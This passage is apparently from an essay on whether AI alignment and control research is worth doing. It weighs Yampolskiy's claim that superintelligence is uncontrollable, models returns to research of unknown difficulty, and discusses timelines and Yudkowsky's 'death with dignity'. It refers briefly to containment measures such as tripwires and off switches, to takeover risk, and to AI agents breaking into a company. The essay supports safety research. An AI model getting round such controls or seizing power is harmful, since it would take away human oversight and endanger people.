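To support step 3, Yampolskiy divides the proposed methods into two groups. In the first, developers limit what a system can do, using sealed environments, off switches and tripwires, but he reports general agreement that these are temporary measures at best. In the second, they try to give the system the right goals, which they probably have to do before they switch it on. Making it follow orders isn't enough, because orders can be ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane when its passenger says "stop" is under control but could kill someone.

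Step 1 gives the argument little support. People sometimes prove that a solution exists before they find one. Claude Shannon proved that the average randomly chosen code for sending messages is arbitrarily good, so at least one good code must exist, but engineers took until the 1990s to build practical codes that came close to his limit. Medical research, however, goes ahead without such proofs. The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't show that control is impossible, and Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows the status of the problem "with any degree of confidence".

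Step 2 restricts the argument to the hardest case, self-improving superintelligence. Yampolskiy leaves average and easy cases to future work and accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. If much less capable systems could also cause a catastrophe, controlling them would lower the total risk. The claim that progress will force people to face the hardest case also assumes that they won't stop before reaching it.

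Yudkowsky had already published a reply to claims like step 3, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length. Yudkowsky argues that the claim that nobody can build a friendly AI system covers every possible mind and every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He offers human beings, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. They are an imperfect counterexample, since nobody controls them and none of them is superintelligent. At most they suggest that a powerful mind could leave people alive without being under human control, which would avoid extinction but not the permanent loss of control. Yampolskiy also quotes Chong, a control engineer, who thinks the problem resembles those in his field's textbooks and that his colleagues could at least plausibly contribute to solving it.

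Impossibility proofs in computer science also tend to cover less than people suppose. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers can still prove that a particular program stops, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Similarly, even if someone proved that nobody can verify every possible AI system, people might still be able to build one they can verify.

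Even if step 3 is true, the case for giving up depends on step 4. One of the definitions that Yampolskiy collects, by Worley, makes it clear how demanding perfection is. Let U_H(x) be how much a human values option x, and U_A(x) how much the AI system values it. The system is aligned with the human over a set of options if, for every pair x and y in the set,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

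A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, and a system fails if it disagrees with the human about even one. A system that swaps the human's 500th and 501st choices and a system that swaps the best outcome with human extinction both fail. Perfect alignment may well be unattainable by this definition, but people would still have good reason to prefer the system with the harmless swap.

Yampolskiy could answer that a small risk adds up if it never goes away. With a constant 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and no chance of surviving forever. But cutting the annual risk to 0.1 percent raises the chance of surviving the century to 90 percent. It also raises the expected time until catastrophe from 100 years to 1,000, which gives people more time to reduce the risk further. So even if perfect control is impossible, it doesn't follow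 that nobody can lower the risk or that lowering it is worth little.

Yampolskiy does not recommend giving up either. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he lists "AI Can't be Safe" among the objections to safety research and rejects the inference that the research is wasted effort. He calls solvability an open question and says that "not trying is the first step towards failure". He also quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who classes "it's unsolvable, so we shouldn't try" as a deflection, an argument from people who accept that the danger is real but look for a reason not to deal with it.

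Showing that control is impossible would require a proof whose assumptions hold for the systems people actually build. Such a proof would be valuable because it would strengthen the case for not building them. Until someone has one, we can only estimate how likely it is that control is impossible. In the discussion under the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the author suggests estimating what the research would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable, then multiplying by the chance that it is. Someone who is 90 percent sure that control is impossible should therefore divide the value of the work by ten, and someone who is 99.9 percent sure should divide it by a thousand. The cuts should be smaller if the research would also make uncontrollable systems somewhat less dangerous.

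### A method that people may not use

Sailors went on dying of scurvy long after doctors had evidence of a cure. James Lind, a naval surgeon, found in 1747 that oranges and lemons restored sick sailors, but the British Admiralty didn't order lemon juice for the fleet until 1795. The physician Gilbert Blane helped persuade the Admiralty, which by then was more useful than running another trial.

Some people think AI is in a similar position. Bensinger and colleagues think the known method is to halt development, and many who agree with them doubt that governments will impose a halt. Supporting this reading requires evidence that the method works and evidence about how companies and governments behave. Their behaviour is less certain because a new law or a frightening accident can change it.

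Anyone who accepts this reading has a reason to change the kind of work they do. Another technical paper may achieve nothing if developers ignore the existing ones. Work that makes the method cheaper, helps countries check that others are complying, or persuades the people who can order its use might achieve a great deal. It might also fail, as political campaigns often do, but mostly because of opposition and cost rather than a lack of ideas.

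### Fermat, Rutherford and perpetual motion

In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For most of the next 350 years, mathematicians could prove this only for particular exponents. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved it for every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67, but nobody knew how to prove it for all exponents. Andrew Wiles announced the first accepted proof in 1993 and, with Richard Taylor's help, repaired a serious gap in it the following year.

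For long stretches, extra effort on the theorem did achieve little. A German prize founded in 1908 attracted more than 600 attempted proofs in its first year, and none was correct. The eventual proof came from the study of elliptic curves, which most specialists pursued for other reasons. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that an existing conjecture about those curves would imply Fermat's theorem, and Wiles set to work. A mathematician in 1908 could not have known to take this route. By 1986 a specialist could see it, though many thought the conjecture itself was out of reach. When a problem has no line of attack, the most useful work may be in a neighbouring field, and a solution may take 350 years, as it did for Fermat's theorem.

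Atomic power took much less time. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards conceived the nuclear chain reaction. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the process would keep itself going.

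Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, nearly all of which missed, and the apparatus consumed far more energy than it released. His mistake was to rule out every other method too. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory in 1932, and because it has no electric charge, the nucleus doesn't repel it as it does a proton. A well-informed physicist could therefore have seen that another method might work. Nobody could have known that one would, because Szilard didn't know which element to use, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence that uranium splits until December 1938. Hamming repeats a story he couldn't vouch for, that a group at Berkeley already had data that would have revealed fission but was too busy building equipment to analyse them.

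Perpetual motion is the case where the pessimists were right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect the angle. Its members were right about all four, though they had no general proof. They understood friction and levers and had seen a great many failures, but physicists didn't formulate the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and mathematicians didn't prove until the nineteenth century that the three constructions are impossible with ruler and compass. But engineers could still build better engines, and James Watt's much more efficient steam engine went into commercial use in 1776.

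These cases show that experts can be wrong about impossibility, but not how often they are. Fermat's theorem and atomic power are famous partly because people solved them, and few remember the problems that scientists abandoned. Yudkowsky's examples of things people might have called impossible (flight, nuclear energy and travel to the Moon) have the same bias. A fair test would take a list of problems that had no line of attack in, say, 1900 and count how many had been solved by 1950.

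The most important difference between controllable superintelligence and perpetual motion is that no established law of nature rules out the former, while the conservation of energy rules out a machine that runs forever and does useful work. The comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem leaves out the deadline for preventing an AI catastrophe, since a proof of the theorem was just as good in 1994 as it would have been in 1694.

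### When more effort achieves little

Inferring "more effort achieves little" from "nobody knows a method" is sound if the risk can't be lowered at all, let alone eliminated. Yampolskiy argues that perfect control is impossible, which is a different claim. The inference is also reasonable, though not certain, if nobody has an approach to try or is likely to find one before the dangerous systems arrive. Even then, the conclusion is about each person's chance of success, and anyone setting priorities would still have to weigh that small chance against the stakes.

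The step fails if the candidate methods are merely untested, or if people have a method and aren't using it. More effort could then achieve a great deal by finding out which candidates work, or by getting the method used.

The argument for lower priority therefore risks changing the meaning of "no known method" partway through. Public admissions by AI companies and the judgement of Bengio and colleagues are good evidence that existing methods are unproven. They are much weaker evidence that nobody has anywhere to start, and no evidence that prevention is impossible. Anyone who accepts premise 2 because of those statements accepts it in a sense that gives premise 3 almost no support.

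## The return on work when a problem's difficulty is unknown

Nobody knows whether a solution to alignment would take ten times as much research as people have done so far or ten thousand times as much. Even so, in a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt showed how to estimate roughly what more research would achieve, by assigning probabilities to different levels of difficulty.

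### Cotton-Barratt's model

Let D, the difficulty of a problem, be the amount of work it takes to solve it. In the model, the problem stays entirely unsolved until that much work is done, and then it is completely solved. Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems that need solving only once and don't closely resemble earlier ones, such as proving a famous conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate what it would cost.

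He suggests that someone is ignorant enough for the model to apply if they see at most a 30 percent chance that D lies in any one tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. (A researcher-year is one year of one researcher's work.) Someone this unsure has little reason to favour one part of the possible range over another, so the simplest approximation to their beliefs is a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the difficulty is equally likely to contain the true value. For example, D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 1 million and 2 million.

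Call the lowest plausible difficulty x and the highest y. On a logarithmic scale the distance from x to y is ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. Work up to some amount z covers ln(z/x) of that distance, and equal distances contain equal shares of the probability, so:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Before anyone starts, the chance that one particular unit of work will bring success is the slope of this curve at z, which is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Once people have done z units of work without success, they know that D is larger than z. They can discard everything below z and spread their belief over what remains, the range from z to y. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then:

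1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

This is slightly higher than the earlier estimate for the same unit, because the remaining range is narrower.

Suppose the difficulty of alignment, D, lies between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and researchers have spent 10,000 without success. The original range covers four factors of ten, each with a 25 percent chance of containing D, so it passes Cotton-Barratt's test. The first 10,000 researcher-years therefore had a 25 percent chance of being enough. Since they weren't, D must now lie between 10,000 and 10 million, a thousandfold range, and ln(1,000) is about 6.9.

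- Doubling the total to 20,000 researcher-years has a chance of success of ln(2) ÷ 6.9, or about 10 percent.
- One more researcher-year has a chance of 1 ÷ (10,000 × 6.9), or about 1.4 in 100,000.

Multiplying the second figure by ten thousand gives 14 percent, more than the 10 percent for the whole doubling, because each researcher-year adds a little less than the one before. By the end of the doubling, another researcher-year adds only half as much as the first did.

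Both figures assume that the problem has a solution. Someone who now puts the chance of that at 50 percent should halve them, to 5 percent and 0.7 in 100,000. They need to use their present belief because past failure is also evidence that the problem is impossible. Someone who started at 50 percent should have dropped to about 43 percent after the first 10,000 fruitless researcher-years. The drop is small because, under the model, those years had at most a one-in-four chance of success even if a solution existed.

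These inputs are invented, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If the highest plausible difficulty were 10 billion researcher-years instead of 10 million, the chance of success from the next doubling would fall only from 10 percent to 5. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt explains that the formula uses the logarithm of the upper limit, so a different guess about that limit can rarely change the answer by more than about a factor of ten. He says the answer can change far more if we believe that the problem is probably impossible, like perpetual motion, or that any solution is certain to be a long way off, like sending people to other stars. In the second case, the next unit of work would still leave the total below the lowest plausible difficulty.

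Uncertainty about how hard alignment is therefore does little on its own to reduce the expected return on research. A sceptic needs evidence for one of those two stronger beliefs.

### Where the model goes wrong

A log-uniform distribution has a sharp upper edge and implies absurd beliefs near it. In the example, people who had spent 5 million researcher-years without success would have to be certain of succeeding within the next 5 million. The model is meant for the middle of the range, where Cotton-Barratt thinks it is within roughly a factor of two of a more realistic, hump-shaped curve.

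He also describes a version with no upper limit on difficulty. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold beliefs that look the same whether they measure difficulty in hours or in centuries. This leads to a Pareto distribution, under which the chance that the next unit of work succeeds after z units of failure is α/z, where α sets how quickly very large difficulties become unlikely. An α of 0.145 matches the example's 1.4 in 100,000 for the next researcher-year and gives a 9.6 percent chance of success from doubling the total work done so far. Each later doubling has the same 9.6 percent chance if all earlier work has failed.

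Choosing α is hard. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of problems that people have solved, but that leaves out the problems they gave up on, so the estimate will probably be too optimistic.

Both versions also go wrong when people know something definite about the work involved. If any solution to alignment required 50,000 researcher-years of testing, the next doubling in the example couldn't succeed. A slow method that was sure to work eventually would instead put an upper limit on the difficulty, but nobody has such a method for aligning a superintelligence.

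Alignment may also be many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt argues that a field of separate problems tends to show the same pattern of returns, provided that their difficulties vary widely, harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and no single problem is worth far more than the others. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, and researchers solve the easiest first. Through most of the field, each doubling of the total work solves about 14 more problems, which is measurable progress. But if preventing a takeover depends almost entirely on the hardest problem, the problems aren't equally valuable, and solving the first 80 could leave the danger nearly unchanged.

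### How far apart two problems can be

In May 2022 Thomas Kwa used the logarithmic model to argue that people often dismiss large problems by claiming, far too casually, that they are much less tractable than smaller ones. In his example, one person says that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Another agrees but replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would cancel most of its advantage under the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula.

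His baseline is a problem that has a 10 percent chance of being solved with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10 percent chance. He thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. With a thousand times the present effort, he thinks humanity would have much better than a 10 percent chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be almost certain to be solved with one doubling, and large, neglected problems that easy are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, whereas 80,000 Hours' scale for solvability covers a ten-thousandfold range.

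Cotton-Barratt's formula illustrates Kwa's point. Uncertainty alone would lower the chance that doubling the work brings success to 1 percent only if the remaining range of difficulty spanned 30 orders of magnitude. Nobody's uncertainty about alignment is that wide. Anyone who puts the chance at 1 percent must believe that a solution is unlikely to exist, or that it is well beyond the reach of the next doubling.

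Kwa allows for three kinds of exception:

- Returns may not be logarithmic. Clearing a huge pile of rubbish from a backyard costs about the same per load from beginning to end.
- The problem may be impossible in theory.
- Nobody may have a line of attack, as in Hamming's example of teleportation.

People who say that nobody knows how to prevent an AI catastrophe sometimes mean the third of these, so Kwa's argument doesn't refute them. It does show that the same conclusion doesn't follow from the weaker claim that alignment is very hard.

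One reader objected that the argument fails for fields with almost no resources, because extreme neglect can be a sign of hidden obstacles and there may be nobody to fund. He had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation working on it. The objection applied more to AI safety in 2014 than it does now.

Another commenter pointed out that the logarithmic model is only a starting point for people who know nothing about a problem's structure. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have solved the problem, since no vaccine could reach billions of people for that price, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. The first million could still be valuable if it attracted the later billions. Alignment might be similar if the last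 stage is a very expensive programme of tests on frontier systems. Early work would then be useful mainly for making that programme possible, and its value would depend on someone paying for the rest.

A third objection is that past failure should count for more than it does in the model. One commenter gave the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem, has tried every technique they know and can't learn any more. It seems reasonable to give the student less than a 1 percent chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. The commenter estimated that researchers had put at least 100,000 hours into technical alignment without agreeing on a solution. The reply was that researchers can learn new material, and that a whole field is less likely than one student to run out of ideas. A hundred thousand hours is also only about 50 years of full-time work for one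 person, which is very little for a science. The objection would be stronger if alignment researchers were repeating the same few approaches, so the variety of their work is better evidence than the number of hours they have spent.

### When only a complete solution counts

A charity that gives cash to poor families does some good with every payment, but with an all-or-nothing problem, nearly all the value comes from solving it completely. A proof that needs 100 steps, for example, is worth little after 99. If alignment is like this, an extra researcher matters only if the world would otherwise have fallen just short of solving it.

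The value of an extra researcher also depends on what would happen without them. In most research, someone else would find the solution a little later. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of nuclear fusion research on this basis. He assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year once fusion works, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. An extra dollar then yields roughly $22 of benefit by moving the solution forward slightly. Alignment, however, has a deadline, so the relevant total is the work people will have done by then, which may be much larger than the total today.

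Return to the example, with D between 10,000 and 10 million researcher-years. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 316,000. Suppose the world will do 300,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline and a campaign could add another 30,000. Someone who treats 316,000 as the known difficulty will conclude that the campaign makes all the difference between failure and success. The model gives a very different answer:

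ln(330,000/300,000) ÷ ln(1,000) ≈ 1.4 percent

In almost every case, the world would either solve the problem without the campaign or fail even with it. If D were certain to be between 100,000 and 1 million, a range with the same middle but only a tenfold spread, the campaign's chance of being decisive would be 4.1 percent. Wider uncertainty makes a campaign less likely to be decisive when its work falls in the middle of the plausible range.

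People who call for a big push on alignment sometimes overlook that they don't know even roughly how much work a solution would take. They argue that the world isn't on track to solve the problem, that a determined effort would solve it, and that the effort is therefore worth nearly as much as the solution. That conclusion holds only if they know roughly how much work is needed.

Wider uncertainty can also raise the value of a campaign. Suppose a pessimist is sure that alignment would take between 1 million and 10 million researcher-years, so a campaign that raises the total from 300,000 to 330,000 has no chance of success. A colleague who thinks the answer could be anywhere from 10,000 to 10 million should put the chance at 1.4 percent. Not knowing the difficulty is equally a reason to doubt people who are confident that their own contribution will be decisive and people who are confident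 that it will be useless.

These numbers fit an attitude that can be called "moderate fatalism". A moderate fatalist expects that their work will probably not decide whether anyone solves alignment in time, but does it anyway because they think the small chance justifies the effort. Whether it does depends on the stakes. Suppose that alignment has a 50 percent chance of being solvable, and that failing to solve it in time would add ten percentage points to the chance of human extinction. The campaign would then save about 5.7 million of today's 8.3 billion people in expectation, or 190 lives for each researcher-year, which few careers match. The calculation ignores partial solutions, which might also help, and assumes that the campaign doesn't speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

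### Whether the work is too early

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has long argued that people should do most of this work later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that AI would at some point deserve "a fair bit of effort", and that the question was when.

Hanson's reasons for waiting are that people will later know more and have more money to spend. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022) adds that detailed knowledge of how systems do concrete tasks has usually been the key to controlling them. He asked AI Impacts to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have worked hard for a lifetime and produced nothing useful. He thinks building up a community of researchers makes sense only shortly before anyone needs it. He also worries that early alarms will teach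 the public to ignore later ones.

Hanson recognises one good reason to start early. If a single AI system might leap suddenly from modest abilities to more power than the rest of the world combined, people would have to act before the leap, without knowing when it would come. Even if the average forecast were two centuries away, the chance of it happening next year could be half a percent, which he concedes would justify doing something. But he thinks such a leap is unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. Even the best locomotives of the nineteenth century got faster and more efficient fairly smoothly. If AI improves in the same way, he expects people to see concrete problems in time to fix them.

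*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, written in reply to Hanson, argues that a sudden leap is only one of several reasons to hurry. Christiano doesn't think a leap is very likely but has long thought alignment research urgent. Gradual progress gives people more warning, but the warning won't help if the research takes longer than the time they have left.

Hanson's advice also depended on his forecast in 2019 that AI of human ability was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. By 2026 many people who follow the field closely expected it much sooner. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) estimates that the year's evidence shortened his own forecast by about a year. He finds it plausible that AI systems could fully automate AI research in 2028, though he also sees a very real chance of a slower path lasting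 into the mid-2030s. He quotes Christiano's view from March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends".

Wiblin also gives reasons why AI progress might be slower. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills automated research requires, or whether training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, will carry over to messier work. Current methods may be unable to supply some crucial ability, and a shortage of computing power might keep automated research from speeding up progress much. He says some people in the industry still think superintelligence is 15 to 25 years away.

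Even 25 years is a quarter of Hanson's minimum, and his two reasons for waiting are weaker over a shorter period. At 3 percent interest, money set aside for a century grows nineteenfold, but over three years it grows by only 9 percent. Researchers also no longer have to imagine the systems, because they can study agents that have broken into a real company. Hanson argues that people should build a field just before they need it. If training a researcher and setting up a laboratory takes five years, that now means building it immediately, and on the shortest forecasts it is already too late. Future systems may still differ too much from present ones, as he worries, but that counts against only some research and no longer supports waiting in general.

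### Why early deadlines get extra weight

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to work on scenarios where dangerous AI arrives soon, even though a short deadline makes it less likely that anyone will solve the problem in time. In the report's running example, the chance of a solution is 49 percent if the world has time for 300,000 researcher-years in total, and 10 percent if it has time for only 20,000. But an extra researcher-year adds 15 times as much to the chance of success under the short deadline, because fewer other researcher-years go into the problem.

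Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years, which he called "soon", with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, which he called "later". His first model multiplies three ratios:

(value of soon work ÷ value of later work) = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

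He asked researchers at the institute for estimates. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if it did arrive soon, and that the later scenario would eventually attract 10 times as much work. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on the soon scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the soon scenario was less likely.

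That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do in future. His second model goes to the other extreme, in which a field that is 1 percent larger today stays 1 percent larger until the deadline. The date then no longer matters, but the amount of work each scenario has already received does. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. On this model, work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

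Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay in between and concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value. His inputs were weak because most of the ratios rested on five people's guesses, which for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. That range is wide enough to reverse the result. He also warned that the conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic.

The 20-year period he called "soon" runs until 2035. If the soon and later scenarios were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would favour the soon scenario by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. But the field has grown, and much of its work is aimed at systems like today's, so the soon scenario is probably less neglected than it was.

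Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor redid the comparison for present forecasts in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they call a rough research note. They ask how much good a person could do if fully automated AI research arrived by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. They agree that the earliest scenario is the most neglected and carries the highest risk of takeover. But a later date gives people time to recruit, raise money and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large.

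Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if the transition came by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because new organisations can't put tens of billions of dollars to good use in a year or two.

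In all these models, extra work can replace missing time. But some research can't go faster however many people join, because each step depends on the result of the last. If no team could finish a line of work before 2028, that work has no chance of solving alignment by then, and the logarithmic curve doesn't apply to it.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that researchers could get round this by leaving unfinished work for AI systems to complete. Even a badly incomplete agenda would point those systems towards questions they might otherwise ignore. One critic replied that half-finished theory is better than nothing, but that a short deadline still cuts its usefulness perhaps tenfold, because it takes time away from work on existing systems. The plan also needs AI systems good enough to finish the research and safe enough to trust with it, so people would have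 to solve part of the alignment problem before handing over the rest.

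## Whether very poor odds leave room to help

Someone can believe that alignment is solvable but see little point in working on it because they think humanity has almost no chance of solving it before dangerous systems arrive. Whether that is a good reason to do something else depends on how much one more piece of work would raise the chance of avoiding an extreme AI catastrophe.

### The same push at different odds

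The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. They are 1 when the chance of surviving is 50 percent and 1/99 when it is 1 percent. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 at 50 percent, about −4.6 at 1 percent and about 4.6 at 99 percent.

A simple model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds wherever they start. If B is the log-odds without extra effort and E is the number of extra units, the chance of survival is:

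p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B + αE))

The slope of this curve is the movability of the outcome, meaning how far one unit of effort shifts its probability:

movability = α × p × (1 − p)

If α is 0.1, a unit of effort multiplies the odds by about 1.1. The gain in the chance of survival then depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | Gain from one unit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
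| 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

Similarly, a day of canvassing can change the result of a close election, but it hardly ever changes a landslide, whichever side is ahead. In this model, people nearly certain of catastrophe have the same reason as people nearly certain of safety to think their work will change little.

Even a gain as small as 0.1 points, though, saves about 8 million lives in expectation. If a unit of effort takes 10,000 researcher-years, that is roughly 800 lives per researcher-year. With these invented figures, a researcher-year would save less than one life in expectation only if the chance of survival were below about one in 80,000. To show that the work isn't worth doing, a pessimist would need to defend either a chance that low or a much smaller α.

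When the chance of success is below 50 percent, each unit of work in this model also adds slightly more than the one before, whereas in the model of unknown difficulty each unit adds less. One unit raises a 1 percent chance by 0.1 percentage points, but ten units raise it by 1.7. A pessimist should therefore care what other people will do. A researcher who joins when the chance is 1 percent adds very little, but if others are about to raise it to 20 percent, the same work adds 16 times as much.

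### When nobody knows the odds

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) extends the model to people who are unsure what p is. Cotton-Barratt wrote the original note, and Carlo Leonardo Attubato suggested the formal model.

The paper begins with the example of a woman campaigning for a bill in a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and she gives the bill even odds. In the other, the mayor has already decided and the members will follow, and she gives the bill even odds only because she doesn't know what the mayor decided. Lobbying the members looks much more useful in the first version.

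For humanity, p is the share of runs in which people would survive if the present world were run forward many times with unnoticeable differences at the start. One person may think people would survive in about half the runs. Another may think they would survive in nearly all or nearly none, and have no idea which. Both would say that humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving.

Since movability is α × p × (1 − p), the expected movability depends on the average of p minus the average of p². The average of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance, a measure of how widely someone's beliefs about p are spread. So:

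expected movability = α × [mean × (1 − mean) − variance]

If someone is certain that p is 50 percent, the variance is zero and the bracket equals 0.25. If they instead split their belief evenly between 1 percent and 99 percent, the variance is 0.2401 and the bracket equals 0.0099, so movability is about 25 times lower. With α at 0.1, one unit of effort raises the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 percentage points in the second.

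For a given mean, then, uncertainty about p always makes effort less valuable. But pessimists who start to doubt their pessimism also raise their mean estimate of p. Suppose someone puts p at 0.1 percent, so that a unit of effort adds 0.01 percentage points. If they come to think there is a 5 percent chance that p is really 50 percent, the same unit adds 0.13 points, 13 times as much. About 93 percent of those 0.13 points comes from the scenario they consider unlikely.

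Forethought uses the model to compare survival with flourishing. It defines survival as avoiding any disaster, whether or not AI causes it, that would destroy almost all of the future's potential value. It defines flourishing as reaching a mostly great future, given survival. Forethought's best guess is that p for flourishing is most likely close to zero, with about a 10 percent chance of being between 0.1 and 0.95 and a small chance of being near 1. This spread makes the expected movability of flourishing about 60 percent lower than it would be if p were certain to equal its mean.

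The reduction for survival is smaller. Forethought thinks people have more evidence about survival, including nuclear near misses, which it believes rule out worlds where survival was guaranteed. If the two aims had looked equally easy to influence before these reductions, survival now looks about twice as promising as the other aim, which implies a reduction of about 20 percent for survival.

The lower figure may not hold for AI. Nuclear near misses are weak evidence about whether anyone can align a superintelligence, and Forethought thinks it possible either that AI takeover will prove easy to avert or that anyone who builds superintelligence will doom humanity. Someone who gives equal weight to survival chances of 1, 50 and 99 percent should cut their estimate by 64 percent, slightly more than Forethought does for flourishing. That still leaves more than a third of the original value.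 Forethought finds it striking how small these reductions are, even for beliefs that make the future look almost settled.

### How much control people have

α can easily matter more than p. Forethought warns that it varies enormously between problems, and that successive units of effort on one problem can shift the log-odds by very different amounts. An unposted letter has almost no chance of arriving, but anyone who walks past a postbox can change that. Its default odds are terrible and α is huge. In the same way, a low chance of survival could mean that the obstacles are immovable, or only that nobody has yet done something fairly easy.

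The formula for expected movability also assumes that α doesn't depend on p, which could be wrong for alignment. If the worlds with a 1 percent chance of survival are the ones where current research methods don't work at all, α for that research is close to zero there, and the research is even less useful than the table indicates. Political work might have a larger α in the same worlds if the danger is easier to see.

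Forethought connects movability to the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework with another formula, in which E now stands for the total effort so far:

tractability = movability × E ÷ (1 − p)

Raising the chance of survival from 98 to 99 percent counts as equally tractable as raising it from 80 to 90 percent, because both remove half of the remaining danger. But the second adds ten percentage points rather than one. Substituting the earlier formula for movability gives a tractability of α × p × E. The problem is therefore barely tractable when doom is nearly certain, although it is then as important as it can be. If safety is nearly certain, the problem is tractable but there is hardly any danger left to remove.

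This makes the sceptic's claim that "more effort achieves little" precise. It also shows that supporting the claim requires evidence about α, but public statements that nobody has a solution are mostly about p.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in an online post that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed said that only the title and the last answer were jokes. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky's pessimism has remained stable since, and that he told a *New York Times* columnist he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI.

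Yudkowsky thought people would struggle to stay motivated if doubling humanity's chance of survival still left it at roughly zero. He proposed that they aim instead for dignity, measured by humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, however low the odds were, and anything that lowers them is undignified. He wasn't telling people to give up, and he thought that enough bits from enough people could in principle save everyone, though he didn't expect it.

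A one-bit gain could raise the chance of survival from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000, saving about 83,000 lives in expectation, or from 50 percent to 67 percent, saving about 1.4 billion. The two gains are equal in dignity, but hardly anyone who cares about the people involved would call them equally good.

Critics replied that this changes people's goal from humanity surviving to their own actions improving its log-odds of survival. The new goal may be better for morale, since someone can make progress on it every week. But adopting it doesn't show that the work helps, and the work adds no dignity if α is zero.

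Projects that start from the same odds rank the same whether their benefits are measured in log-odds or in probability. But a donor choosing between AI alignment and malaria prevention needs to know how many lives a bit of dignity is worth, so she has to convert it back into a probability.

Using log-odds can also lead to bad choices about risk. One commenter compared a guaranteed 0.5 percent chance of survival with a coin flip between a 0.1 percent chance and a 1 percent chance. The coin flip gives people a 0.55 percent chance overall, so they should take it. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32 percent, so someone maximising expected log-odds would turn it down.

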